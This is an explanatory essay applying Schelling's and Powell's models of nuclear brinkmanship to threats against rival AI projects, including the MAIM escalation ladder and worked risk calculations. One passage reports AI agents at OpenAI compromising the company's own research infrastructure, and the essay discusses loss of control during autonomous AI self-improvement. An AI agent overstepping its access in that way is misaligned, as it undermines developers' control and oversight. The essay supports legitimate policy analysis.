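# Threats that leave something to chance against rival AI projects

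## Why a threat to attack a rival's AI project is hard to believe

A threat that leaves something to chance is a threat to create a risk of war that neither side fully controls, instead of a threat to choose war. The American economist Thomas Schelling developed the idea during the Cold War, when nuclear-armed states were making threats they could not carry out without ruining their own countries. Since 2025 several writers on AI policy have argued that nuclear-armed states will threaten to sabotage, or in extreme cases bomb, one another's most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) projects. These threats are hard to believe for the same reason, because carrying them out could ruin the state that made them. Nobody has publicly documented a case in which one state used threats to force another to halt an AI project, so arguments on the subject rely on theory and on comparison with other kinds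 of threat.

### What a nuclear power might fear

Rivals fear superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. No company or state is known to have such a system. *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, from the American nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a dilemma for other states: a state that kept control of a superintelligence could use it against its rivals, and one that lost control would endanger every country, including its own.

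*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) describes how the military danger might arise. AI systems working as scientists and engineers could produce missile defences, drones and cyberweapons faster than any rival could copy or counter them. If the missile defences could block a retaliatory strike, their owner could attack another nuclear power without fearing the response.

It is disputable whether advanced AI would let a rival destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, gives two reasons to doubt this: a nuclear power can keep its command systems off outside networks, and even an ingenious attack on its arsenal would probably leave dozens of warheads that it could still launch. A government that trusts its arsenal to survive has much less reason to risk a war over a rival's AI project, so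 how believable its threat is depends partly on which side of this debate is right.

The other fear is an AI accident, in which an AI system causes serious harm that its developer did not intend. In the extreme case, the developer loses control of the system. Hendrycks and Khoja think the danger is greatest during an "intelligence recursion", their term for fully autonomous AI research in which each generation of AI builds the next with very little human supervision. Even allies of the country doing this research would then have reason to be alarmed.

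Reports from AI companies in 2026 have made AI that builds its own successor seem less remote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in June in *When AI builds itself* that such a system could arrive sooner than most institutions are ready for, though "we are not there yet" and the outcome is not inevitable. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, Fortune (2026) reported, and the company's engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025.

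OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) reports that the company now has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents (programs that work through a task largely on their own) for every workday of human labour. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. These are OpenAI's own measurements, and it warns that the amount of code or the number of experiments is a poor guide to the pace of research. Still, it has publicly said that it aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028, so a foreign government can learn of this aim without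 spies.

In the same account, OpenAI reports a small failure. On 20 July 2026 it found that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down a service that its training runs depended on. OpenAI also concedes that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely.

### Deterrence, compellence, denial and credibility

From here on, the threatener is the state that makes a threat, and the developer is the state whose AI project the threat concerns. Private companies build the leading systems in the United States, so "developer" there covers both the government and those companies. This is a simplification, because a government might have trouble making the companies stop even if it wanted to.

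Deterrence means persuading a rival not to start something by threatening to punish the rival or make the attempt fail. For example, a government might warn, before anyone has begun, that it will disable any data centre used to train a superintelligence. Compellence means persuading a rival to stop or undo something it is already doing. For example, a government might damage one substation after another until a developer shuts down a training run that is under way. With AI, the two are hard to separate. Companies hand over research to their AI systems gradually, so a threat that began as deterrence may become compellence without either side being able to say exactly when.

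Denial means influencing a rival by making its project fail, for example by corrupting the training data so that the finished model works badly. It differs from punishing the rival for continuing, such as by blockading its ports until it gives up the model. A threat of denial can also deter, since few governments will spend heavily on a project that they expect a rival to wreck.

A threat is credible to the extent that the threatened side believes it would be carried out. A developer that thinks a threat of missile strikes on its data centres is a bluff will keep training. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says the threatener needs both the ability to do what it threatens, such as corrupting a training run, and the will to do it.

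### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for such threats is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It comes from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that seeks dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt, and that expectation alone may deter it.

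Delaney points out that the paper makes two claims, which readers have tended to treat as one. The first is that MAIM is already the default, because states have the motive and the means to disrupt each other's projects and will do so if they feel threatened enough. The second is that governments should make this condition more stable. A reader could accept either claim and reject the other. To that end, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to tell each other in advance how they would respond, let rivals see into their data centres, and build those data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

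The responses form an escalation ladder, a ranked list of hostile steps:

1. Espionage. Intelligence services find out how far the rival's project has come and where its weak points are. Hendrycks and Khoja regard this as routine work that agencies do even when the stakes are low.
2. Covert sabotage. The threatener damages the project and hides its own part in the damage. It might poison the data from which a model learns, or, in an example of Delaney's, pay local criminals to cut fibre-optic cables or damage a data centre's connection to the grid.
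3. Overt cyberattack. The threatener disrupts the computers or their power supply openly enough for the developer to see that this was an attack.
4. Strikes on data centres. Missiles or bombs destroy the buildings and the chips inside, which the literature calls a kinetic attack.
5. Wider hostilities. The threatener goes after things that have nothing to do with AI.

Delaney's own list extends to nuclear strikes on AI infrastructure and high-altitude nuclear explosions, whose electromagnetic pulse would wreck electronics across a continent. Delaney also expects that states would be much less likely to use the harsher steps.

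MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a critical but constructive response to the proposal, gives two reasons to escalate step by step. The developer gets a chance to back down before the worst happens, and the threatener, which cannot be sure how well the milder measures work, finds out whether it needs the harsher ones. MIRI also notes that the harshest step is different in kind because it puts more than the AI project at risk.

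The ladder needs a threshold, an act or capability that sets off the response. In a passage that MIRI quotes, Hendrycks gives the example of a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He expects such a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and sabotage it. Critics doubt both that rivals would notice and that the threshold is clear enough to enforce.

### Ability and will

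Ability is the easier of the two parts of credibility to accept, at least for now. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier AI development needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. They also describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax. This advantage could shrink, and Barnett and Scher ask whether sabotage would work repeatedly, because each attack shows the developer a vulnerability to fix and the threatener may run out of methods.

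The threatener's will to attack is the harder part to believe. Wildeford explains in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence holds because a country that had suffered a nuclear attack would be very likely to retaliate devastatingly. Such a country would already have lost most of what it could protect by holding back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, because the threatener acts before the rival's project is finished. That answers the complaint that MAIM fails to copy the nuclear model, but it makes the problem of will worse, because the threatener has to move first, while its own cities are intact, against a state that could destroy them.

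The choice it faces can be written down. Suppose:

1. $L$ is the loss that the threatener expects if it leaves the project alone. This already allows for the chance that the project fails or turns out harmless.
2. $s$ is the probability that an attack stops the project.
3. $r$ is the probability that the attack leads to nuclear war, and $W$ is the loss from that war.

The threatener's expected loss is $L$ if it leaves the project alone and $(1-s)L + rW$ if it attacks. Attacking is better only if $sL > rW$, and a developer that reasons the same way will believe the threat only if it thinks the threatener believes this condition holds.

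If a missile strike had a 0.8 chance of stopping the project and a 0.3 chance of starting a nuclear war, it would make sense only for a threatener that considers the rival's success more than three-eighths as bad as a nuclear war. For a covert cyberattack with a 0.1 chance of success and a 0.01 chance of starting a nuclear war, the threshold would be only a tenth. The developer could easily believe a threat of such a cyberattack, but would have little reason to give in to it, since the project would have a 0.9 chance of surviving.

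Nobody knows the value of $r$. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflict, which gives governments little experience to go on, and that AI infrastructure is so closely tied to economic and military power that the victim might think an attack was meant as something larger than it was. Barnett and Scher call the destruction of data centres a dramatic escalation from present relations between the United States and China, and note that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime. $L$ is also uncertain. It is low while the project is young and its effects are speculative, and it rises as the project nears success. The threat of a strike therefore becomes easier to believe as the rival has less time left to heed it.

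Delaney gives about a 60% chance that China would mount attacks serious enough to delay American AI development by six months or more, if it expected an American superintelligence to end its standing as a great power. Delaney also gives about a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. These are one analyst's judgements, not based on data, but they are useful for showing how much doubt remains even after granting the largest premise, that China holds this expectation. American officials might also remember that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and treat the next one as a bluff.

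The lower rungs have a different weakness. In a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, observe that a developer that halts its programme loses essentially the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged. A developer that obeys the threat is certain to lose the programme, while one that defies it loses the programme only if the sabotage works. A threat of pure denial therefore gives a determined developer little reason to stop. The argument is weaker for missiles, which would also destroy chips that the developer could have kept for other work if it had complied, but it is doubtful that the threatener would be willing to launch them.

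OpenAI's experience gives a rough idea of how a developer might absorb limited interference. In August 2026 the company tightened security on work with its Astra model, and in the following week the computing power allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models of that class fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the fall. In the July shutdown, by contrast, the loss of a shared service caused a sharp drop in this kind of training while teams rebuilt their way of working. OpenAI imposed both disruptions on itself, with its hardware undamaged and no enemy trying to prolong them. Even so, the contrast suggests that sabotage aimed at a single model could set the developer back much less than sabotage that made it distrust the systems all its projects share.

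Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the lower rungs are useful even if they fail to stop a project. A developer that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may choose less provocative methods. It also learns from each small attack that the threatener is serious. But these attacks are weaker evidence that the threatener would move to the next rung, because a state willing to corrupt training data may not be willing to bomb a data centre on the soil of a nuclear power. The developer can reason that the threatener will stop escalating before it endangers itself, and carry on.

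Schelling considered this problem for nuclear war. He asked how a state can put real pressure on a rival with the prospect of a war that both know it would never choose to start.

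## Schelling's argument that risk can be threatened when war cannot

Schelling argued that a state can take, or stand ready to take, a step that might end in war even though both governments try to prevent it. He makes the argument in chapter 8 of *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980), first published in 1960. He had written the chapter a year earlier as a RAND paper, and he returned to the idea in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He reasons from Cold War examples and does not test the argument against a record of cases.

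### Why neither "we will" nor "we may" is enough

Carrying out a serious threat usually hurts the state that made it, and once the act it wanted to prevent has happened, it gains little by punishing it. A state making an ordinary threat therefore has to commit itself, either by showing that it would be forced to act or by accepting penalties that would make inaction worse. Schelling's example is the American troops in Western Europe, who served as a "trip wire". Their acknowledged purpose was to convince the Soviet Union that a war there would involve the United States whether or not it wanted to take part.

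It is very hard for a country to commit itself to its own destruction. Schelling imagines a European state with a small nuclear force that orders the Soviet Union out of Hungary and threatens terrible damage if it stays. The Soviet Union ignores the order because the state has no convincing way to bind itself to a suicidal act.

A government does not make its threat of nuclear war credible by saying only that it *may* act, because it admits that it still has the choice. The opponent can expect it to hold back rather than choose nuclear war. If the opponent then goes ahead and nothing happens, it learns that this government abstains when given a clear choice. A developer could reason the same way about a rival that said it "might" bomb a data centre.

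Schelling thinks people misunderstand the advice to keep the enemy guessing. Making the enemy guess about the threatener's motives does little good, since it will probably guess right, but it helps to keep the enemy guessing about events that neither side fully controls. The threat then takes the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

### A small risk in place of a large war

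Schelling illustrates the argument with two people in a rowing boat. If one says, "Row, or I'll tip the boat over and drown us both," the other will not believe it. If the first person starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other will be more impressed. Drowning has no milder form, but a small chance of drowning is nearly equivalent to a lesser harm. A government might likewise be willing to create a small risk of a war too terrible to threaten outright.

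Rocking the boat differs from bluffing because the boat must really be in danger. A bluffer relies on the opponent wrongly expecting a threat to be carried out later. The person rocking the boat has already acted, and the danger exists whatever either of them would prefer afterwards. Schelling points out that a government cannot simply announce that it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 per cent ready today. It has to do things that leave everyone less sure of keeping the conflict under control, such as bringing in new weapons, breaking a limit that both sides had observed, or taking on headstrong allies.

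Scaling down the threat also protects the threatener against its own mistakes. If it threatens certain war and the opponent goes ahead anyway, it must fight or lose its credibility. If it had threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war, it could carry out the threat and still have nineteen chances in twenty of avoiding war. This matters most when the threatener has misjudged how committed the opponent is, or when the opponent cannot stop its own allies or commanders. A government that cannot quickly halt the private companies building its AI systems would have a similar lack of control. But lowering the risk also makes the threat safer for the opponent, so the threat may not work if the risk is too low.

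Compellence, such as making a rival stop something, often requires a state to start the punishment first and keep it up until the rival gives way. Schelling illustrates this with two drivers: one who parks across the road can wait while the other decides whether to collide, but one who wants to move a parked car has to drive at it. A state cannot sensibly start a certain disaster this way, because both sides would suffer it before the rival could comply. But it can sensibly impose a 1 per cent chance of disaster each week, provided the rival can comply soon enough to keep the total risk tolerable.

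Schelling's ideal device for threatening a risk of war is a black box containing a roulette wheel. The wheel spins once a day, with odds that both sides know, and on the wrong number the box sets off total war. Its owner cannot stop it, and it runs until the other side meets the owner's demands. If the daily odds of war are too high, the box may go off while the rival is still preparing to comply.

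The danger therefore depends partly on how long the rival needs to comply. At 1 per cent a week, the total risk is about 10 per cent after ten weeks and about 41 per cent after a year. A developer could probably halt a training run quickly, but might need much longer to convince a foreign government that it had no other run under way elsewhere.

In the Hungarian example, the small nuclear state can do something similar without a box. Each day it sends a missile over the Soviet Union, carrying a nuclear weapon and a random device that may set it off. Some might explode over cities, some over empty land, and the Soviet Union might shoot others down. The state only has to keep sending missiles, without ever needing the resolve to start an all-out war, while Soviet responses that neither government can fully predict make such a war more likely. Schelling offers this as an analogy for less outlandish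 actions, and he does not claim that it would always succeed. If the threatener can call off the process, the opponent may hold firm and hope that it does, and the contest becomes a war of nerves. That is still better for the threatener than letting the opponent win by default.

### Climbers on a slope

Pressing a rival in this way is called brinkmanship. In a 2023 study of its psychology, the political scientists Pauly and McDermott retell the best-known image from *Arms and Influence*. Two mountaineers who disagree about something are roped together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, since both would die. But either can step closer to the edge, stand on one foot or dance about on loose gravel. The climber who cares less about the dispute should be the first to find the risk unbearable and give in.

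Schelling describes the brink as a curved slope that gets steeper as the climbers go down. The slope is also irregular, so neither the climbers nor anyone watching can tell how much more dangerous the next step will be. If the brink were a sharp edge, a climber could stand there safely and decide whether to jump, and the threat would again depend on a choice that nobody expects the climber to make.

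### Limited war and troops in harm's way

Schelling thinks a limited war can serve some of the same purpose as a roulette box. It inflicts losses on the enemy and raises the chance of a general war that neither side wants. The threat of a limited war may therefore deter an enemy that expects to win it. Suppose the Soviet Union closed the roads to West Berlin and the Western powers sent an armoured column to reopen them. Even if the column achieved little militarily, it might put pressure on the Soviet Union because the clash could grow into a general war.

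Schelling describes troops stationed in a dangerous place as a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily probability of war rises as the enemy passes from one to the next. Such troops are usually pictured as a single trip wire, which either sets off a war or fails. A government that puts soldiers in or near a neutral country may become so involved that even it does not know whether it could stay out of a fight after an invasion.

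Schelling extends the reasoning to hostile acts well short of war, such as sinking ships, blockading ports and jamming communications. It could also make sabotage a stronger threat. Sabotage that only obstructs a project gives a determined developer little reason to stop, but if each act also carries some chance of war, the developer risks losing more than the project. The threat works only if stopping ends the danger, and the threatener faces the same danger until then.

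### Where the chance comes from

Accidents are the most familiar source of this risk. A crisis makes them more likely because forces go on alert and each side has more reason to react quickly in case the other strikes first. Leaders can raise the risk by moving forces closer to the enemy or putting them on higher alert. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling's purest real example of a threat that leaves something to chance is a fighter jet "buzzing" another aircraft, where the pilot flies dangerously close to frighten the other side and risks a collision.

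Governments may also mistake a false alarm for an attack, or correctly see that a rival has misunderstood them and fear what it will do as a result. Subordinates and allies may act without permission. Hymans, Pauly and colleagues (2023), in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship*, a roundtable on Pauly and McDermott's study, give the example of Sir Arthur Harris, who went on bombing German cities in 1944 after the head of the Royal Air Force told him to concentrate his bombers on oil and transport.

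Even calm leaders of an orderly government cannot fully predict what their government will do. Many people take part in a decision, and they disagree about values and the enemy's intentions. A hurried decision may depend on who is in the room and which studies are ready. Secrecy limits how much they can prepare. Schelling concludes that no government has a firm plan for every contingency, or even for every important one it can foresee. He adds that governments have good reasons not to advertise this, so the threat mostly goes unspoken.

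The remaining source of risk is mutual alarm. In Schelling's example, an armed householder meets an armed burglar at night. Both would rather the burglar left quietly, but each may shoot for fear that the other is about to. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asked whether two rational players could drive each other to attack in this way. In the version in *The Strategy of Conflict*, peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, a war that both start 0, and being taken by surprise −0.5. Each player also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality.

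If that chance is 20 per cent for both, both still prefer to hold back, but if it is 80 per cent, both attack. The turning point is 50 per cent, and it falls as a first strike becomes more valuable. With payoffs of 0.9 for striking first and −0.9 for being struck, it would be 10 per cent. Below the turning point, fear of the other side adds nothing to the risk, and above it, war is certain, so in this model a threatener cannot use mutual alarm to raise the risk gradually. If AI made nuclear arsenals easier to destroy, as some governments may fear, the turning point would be lower and the danger of passing it greater.

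### Three ideas that are easy to confuse with it

In what writers on nuclear strategy call the madman theory, a leader pretends to be mad so that the enemy will believe he would choose war. Schelling's threatener can be sane and known to be sane. Pauly and McDermott say in the roundtable that a leader may have to be irrational to start a nuclear war, but not to risk one. The two ideas overlap, since Schelling lists madness among the causes of unintended war and thought that seeming fully rational did not always help a leader.

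Schelling's argument does not require handing the decision to a machine. A device that launched every missile in response to any attack would make punishment certain and leave nobody free to call it off. The roulette box is also a machine, but it creates only a chance of war, and Schelling uses it to isolate the kind of risk that ordinary armies create in a crisis.

A leader can stake his reputation on a threat by promising on television to act. He will look weak if he backs down, so he may come to prefer acting. This can make a threat of sanctions or an air strike believable, but probably not a threat of nuclear war, which is worse than almost any humiliation. A leader who threatens a risk never has to prefer war. He also loses less if the enemy defies him and no war follows, because the enemy has little reason to think it overestimated the risk. Schelling compares this to surviving Russian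 roulette, which should not convince the player that the game is safe.

### Do leaders ever lose control?

The most serious objection came from Robert Powell, a political scientist, who argued in 1985 that if both sides' arsenals can survive a first strike, every step towards all-out war remains a choice. A rational leader will refuse the last step, so nothing is left to chance unless somebody acts irrationally. Pauly and McDermott accept much of this. A mid-air collision does not start a nuclear war, and even an accidental nuclear explosion would not do so unless a leader chose to respond. They therefore think that if a crisis slips out of control, leaders will probably still be able to decide whether to pull back before all-out war.

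Schelling's supporters have often pointed to the outbreak of war in 1914 as a case of events running out of control. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, whom Hymans and colleagues cite, found little evidence for this. In his account, the German chancellor chose to stop trying to keep the peace. Other scholars dispute this reading.

Pauly and McDermott reply that a choice can be a source of chance. A leader may be frightened, humiliated, bent on revenge or acting on a false report, so neither the leader nor the enemy can be sure in advance what the leader will decide. In a limited war, a government with perfect control of its own forces may still cross a line that the other side has not made clear, and the other side must then choose how to respond. This seems to be the best answer to Powell, though it implies that the risk depends on people being less than fully rational or well informed.

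Pauly and McDermott say that Schelling took the decision away from human beings. This is true of his roulette box but less accurate about the rest of the chapter, where he writes of panic, misunderstanding and officials reacting to something they have never faced before. He claims that the decision is not "altogether" under the threatener's control, which leaves room for a person to make it.

However, the threat is harder to use if the chance comes from how people react. A government can roughly choose how close its aircraft fly to the enemy's, but not how angry the enemy's president will be after a crash. Pauly and McDermott mention a related criticism by Peter Katzenstein and Lucia Seybert, that Schelling treats unmeasurable uncertainty as a risk with known odds. No government could calculate a number like the one-in-twenty chance Schelling uses to make his logic clear.

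The target must also notice the danger, because the threat works only through what the target believes, as Marika Landau-Wells, another contributor to the roundtable, stresses. An accident that could happen anyway gives the threatener no leverage, and the target has to be able to imagine a plausible path from the incident to a nuclear launch. Pauly and McDermott note that leaders tend to overestimate their control over events. A developer's government might therefore be in real danger of war but feel no pressure to stop its AI project, in which case the threatener would have created the risk without gaining anything.

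## Formal models of brinkmanship and a worked example

Schelling explained why a state might threaten a risk of war, but he did not work out how much risk each side would accept or which side would give way. Robert Powell, who objected in 1985 that the last step to all-out war is always somebody's choice, later built mathematical models of these contests. The models show how rational governments would behave if a crisis could slip out of control. They assume that it can, so they cannot settle his objection.

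### The greatest risk a state will run

Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's resolve as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike that it would run in order to prevail. Throughout a crisis, each state chooses between giving way and holding on a little longer. Suppose:

1. $g$ is what the state gains if its rival gives way.
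2. $c$ is what it loses by giving way itself.
3. $d$ is what it loses if the crisis ends in a nuclear strike.

If the state holds on through a risk $r$ and its rival then gives way, it can expect $(1-r)g - rd$. If it gives way at once, it gets $-c$. Holding on is better until the risk reaches

$$R = \frac{g+c}{g+d}$$

A state that would gain 10 by prevailing, lose 10 by giving way and lose 100 in a nuclear strike has a resolve of 20/110, or about 18%. Resolve quantifies Schelling's point that the climber who cares less gives in first. It also explains why one state can still have an advantage over another when each has an arsenal that can destroy the other country.

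Powell says the model applies only if both sides regard some outcome as worse than giving way and can act to make that outcome more likely. If a government thought that a rival's superintelligence would be as bad for it as a nuclear war, $c$ would equal $d$ and its resolve would be 100%. It would then accept any risk of war, so the developer could not make it back down by threatening one.

### Why a crisis needs uncertainty

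If both states know which of them is more resolute, the model predicts no crisis. The less resolute state knows its rival will always accept more risk, so it gives way before running any. States get into a crisis when each thinks it may be the more resolute.

In Powell's simplest version, the risk of disaster rises as long as the crisis lasts, and each state decides how high it will let the risk go. He compares this to an auction in which everyone pays the second-highest bid. The state willing to run more risk wins, but both run the risk until the loser gives up.

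In Powell's model, a state's resolve is the highest risk of disaster it would accept in return for certain victory. States usually give up well before the risk gets that high. In one of his numerical cases, each state thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10%. A state whose own resolve is 10% then runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because holding on longer would increase the risk of disaster and make victory only somewhat more likely. Powell chose the numbers to illustrate the model, not to estimate the danger of a real crisis.

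Powell also cites Barry Nalebuff's result that the total risk does not depend on how quickly the danger grows, because states in a faster crisis give up sooner. A threatener would therefore gain nothing by escalating faster. But the result assumes that a state can give up as soon as it decides to, whereas a developer might need months to convince a rival that it had stopped.

The model predicts the most danger when neither side can tell who is more resolute. As one state comes to believe that its rival is tougher, the chance of disaster first rises, because the contest looks closer. It then falls, because the state becomes fairly sure that it would lose and gives up early. Governments know little about how much risk their rivals would run over AI. Delaney puts the odds that China would attack, and that the United States would then back down, at only somewhat better than even each. These odds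 suggest a contest close enough for the model to predict real danger.

### Crises that proceed move by move

Powell's earlier models represent a crisis as a sequence of moves. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), two states that can destroy each other take turns without full knowledge of the opponent's values. In 1988 he published a version in which both sides have private information. The chapter *The dynamics of nuclear brinkmanship* in his 1990 book *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* also models Schelling's threat this way.

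The crises in that chapter are very short, a limit that Powell addresses in the next chapter, *Stability and longer brinkmanship crises*. In the longest one, the challenger disputes the status quo, each side takes two steps towards the brink, and the defender submits. In an AI version, a developer might begin an intelligence recursion, and a rival might respond by corrupting its training data. The developer carries on and warns that it will answer further attacks. The rival disables a substation, the developer puts its forces on alert, and the rival gives up.

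The developer also learns about the rival's resolve from each step. If the rival goes on to attack the substation, it probably isn't the type that would have stopped after corrupting the data, so the developer should raise its estimate. This may persuade the developer to stop even if the attack does little damage.

In the model in *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, the more resolute state does not necessarily prevail, contrary to the conclusion of several earlier analyses. Powell's 2003 model suggests that this is because a state holds on longer if its rival believes it to be tough, and gives up sooner if it believes its rival to be tough. A state with modest resolve but a reputation for toughness can therefore outlast a more resolute rival. Conversely, China's many unfulfilled "final warnings" might make it harder for China to win even a dispute that it cared about more than its rival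 did.

According to an abstract catalogued with Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence and the Strategy of Limited Retaliation*, reducing misperception can make a crisis less stable, and giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely. The first finding is relevant to the MAIM proposal that rivals be able to see into each other's data centres. A government that discovered its rival was less determined than it had feared might press on with something it would otherwise have dropped. The finding is only a caution, however, because inspectors would learn about a project's progress more easily than about a government's willingness to risk war.

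### More force, more risk

Military strength hardly matters in these early models. Powell added it in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015). In his model, using more force makes a state more likely to win if events stay under control, but it also makes a nuclear catastrophe more likely. According to a summary of the work for a talk at Columbia University's Saltzman Institute, a challenger known to be the more resolute side adds force until the gain in its chance of success no longer outweighs the extra danger.

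Suppose the threatener would lose 100 in a nuclear war and 20 if the project succeeded. The missile strike described earlier has a 0.8 chance of stopping the project and a 0.3 chance of starting a nuclear war, so it would prevent an expected loss of 16 but add an expected war loss of 30. The covert cyberattack, with chances of 0.1 and 0.01, would prevent an expected loss of 2 and add 1. Only the cyberattack is worthwhile. If the project's success would instead mean a loss of 50, the strike would prevent an expected loss of 40 while still adding 30, and it would be the better choice.

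One of Powell's main results is that a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side. If the threatener chooses how hard to attack, it is the challenger, and it would use milder sabotage against a developer it expected to hold firm.

The 2015 model also formalizes the stability-instability paradox, the idea that making a major war more dangerous can make minor conflicts more common. When extra force brings a greater increase in risk, states fight less at high levels of violence and more at low levels. In the example with a loss of 50, if the strike's chance of starting a war rose from 0.3 to 0.45, the threatener would lose more from the strike than it gained and would go back to the cyberattack. A developer's government that made strikes on its data centres more dangerous might therefore face more covert sabotage.

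A set of slides by CNA (2021), an American defence research organisation, applies Powell's reasoning to Taiwan. A chart places an amphibious assault, an assault with missile strikes across the region, and nuclear use by China on a curve. Each step gives China a better chance of victory but a higher risk of all-out nuclear war, and each country's resolve limits how far it will go. The MAIM ladder could be drawn the same way, with the chance of halting the project in place of the chance of victory.

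A threatener would most like an effective operation that carries little risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that limited conventional threats can coerce a nuclear-armed adversary in a crisis if, among other conditions, the challenger has an option that can succeed without crossing the level of escalation it wants to avoid. Probably no one has such an option against a well-protected AI project, since the damage from the quietest forms of sabotage is also the easiest to repair.

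More force may not always mean more risk. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 paper, also models a conventional war between states that could become nuclear by accident. A quick, decisive operation could be safer than a weak one if it prevented a long fight. Similarly, one attack that ended a training run might be less dangerous than months of partly successful ones, although the victim would find the larger attack harder to ignore.

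### A threat against an AI project, with numbers

The numbers in this example are assumptions, and nobody knows the real values. A threatener demands that a developer halt a project, and backs the demand with a round of confrontation, such as openly disabling power equipment while its navy gathers nearby. Suppose:

1. $q$ is the chance that a round leads to war.
2. $w$ is what war would cost each side.
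3. $v$ is what finishing the project is worth to the developer.
4. $l$ is what the threatener loses if the project succeeds.

The threatener mounts one round, so that the danger is real. The developer then either stops or faces another round like it, after which the project will be finished. If it stops, it gains and loses nothing. If it goes on, it expects $(1-q)v - qw$, so it should stop if

$$q > \frac{v}{v+w}$$

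If the threatener does nothing, it loses $l$. If it mounts the round and expects the developer then to stop, its expected loss is $qw$. It should accept the round if

$$q < \frac{l}{w}$$

Both thresholds come from Powell's formula for resolve. The developer gains $v$ by prevailing and loses nothing by giving way. The threatener gains nothing new by prevailing, but loses $l$ by giving way.

The threat can work only if $q$ is high enough to stop the developer and low enough for the threatener to accept. With $w$ set at 100, the workable range of $q$ depends on the other two values as follows.

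| Worth to developer ($v$) | Loss to threatener ($l$) | Developer stops if $q$ is above | Threatener accepts if $q$ is below | Workable range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 9% | 20% | 9% to 20% |
| 50 | 20 | 33% | 20% | none |
| 50 | 50 | 33% | 50% | 33% to 50% |

When the developer values the project at 50 and the threatener would lose only 20 from it, the developer will continue at any risk of war that the threatener would accept. When both figures are 50, the threat can work, but only if it carries at least a one-in-three chance of war.

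Whether a range exists depends on how the two sides' stakes compare. If the project is worth as much to the developer as it would cost the threatener, there is always a range, because $v/(v+w)$ is always smaller than $v/w$. But as both stakes grow, the range moves upwards, so the threat must carry more risk. If the cost of war is 100, the range starts at 9% when both stakes are 10, at 33% when both are 50, and at 50% when both are 100. A small chance of war might be enough to stop a project of modest value, but probably not one that the developer expects to produce superintelligence.

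The threat is stronger if the operation might also halt the project by itself. If it has a 50% chance of doing so, a developer that continues is half as likely to finish and expects $(1-q)v/2 - qw$. At $v=50$, the developer's threshold falls from 33% to 20%. If the threatener's loss is 20, the two thresholds meet at 20%, which leaves no usable range of risk. If the loss is 50, the range widens to between 20% and 50%.

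Denial also helps with a problem that the simple example does not show. If the developer ignores the first round and looks certain to ignore the next, a threatener that can only create risk would risk war for nothing by continuing. A developer that foresees this can ignore the threat from the start.

An operation with a 50% chance of halting the project may be worth carrying out even against a developer that will never stop voluntarily. The threatener's expected loss is $qw + (1-q)l/2$, which is below $l$ if $q$ is less than 33% when $l$ is 50, or less than 11% when $l$ is 20. With $v$ and $l$ both at 50, a risk between 20% and 33% should stop the developer, and the threatener would be willing to carry out the operation if the developer continued. This is probably the strongest argument for combining denial with risk, but it depends on sabotage that works half the time.

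### Misjudged risk and repeated rounds

Both sides know $q$ in the example, but real governments can only guess at it. The top of the range is about twice the bottom in the first row of the table, and only one and a half times the bottom in the last. Estimates of the danger during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 differed much more than that. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) reports that Daniel Ellsberg, a young analyst in one of the American working groups, and his immediate superiors put the chance of war between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. President Kennedy reportedly put it between one in three and even. Ellsberg later decided that the higher estimates were right, because he had not known at the time how far the leaders were losing control of events.

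The threat fails if either side underestimates the risk. If the true risk is 15% and the developer believes it is 5%, the developer carries on and both sides run a risk that achieves nothing. If the true risk is 30% and the threatener believes it is 15%, the threatener runs more risk than it would knowingly accept.

The example also assumes that the danger ends when the developer stops, which Dixit and colleagues treat as a condition for brinkmanship to work. Suppose a 5% chance of war remained after the developer stopped, perhaps because forces were still on alert or malware was still spreading. Most of the range in the first row of the table would then disappear, because the developer would stop only if the risk were above about 14%, and the threatener would accept the round only if it were below about 16%.

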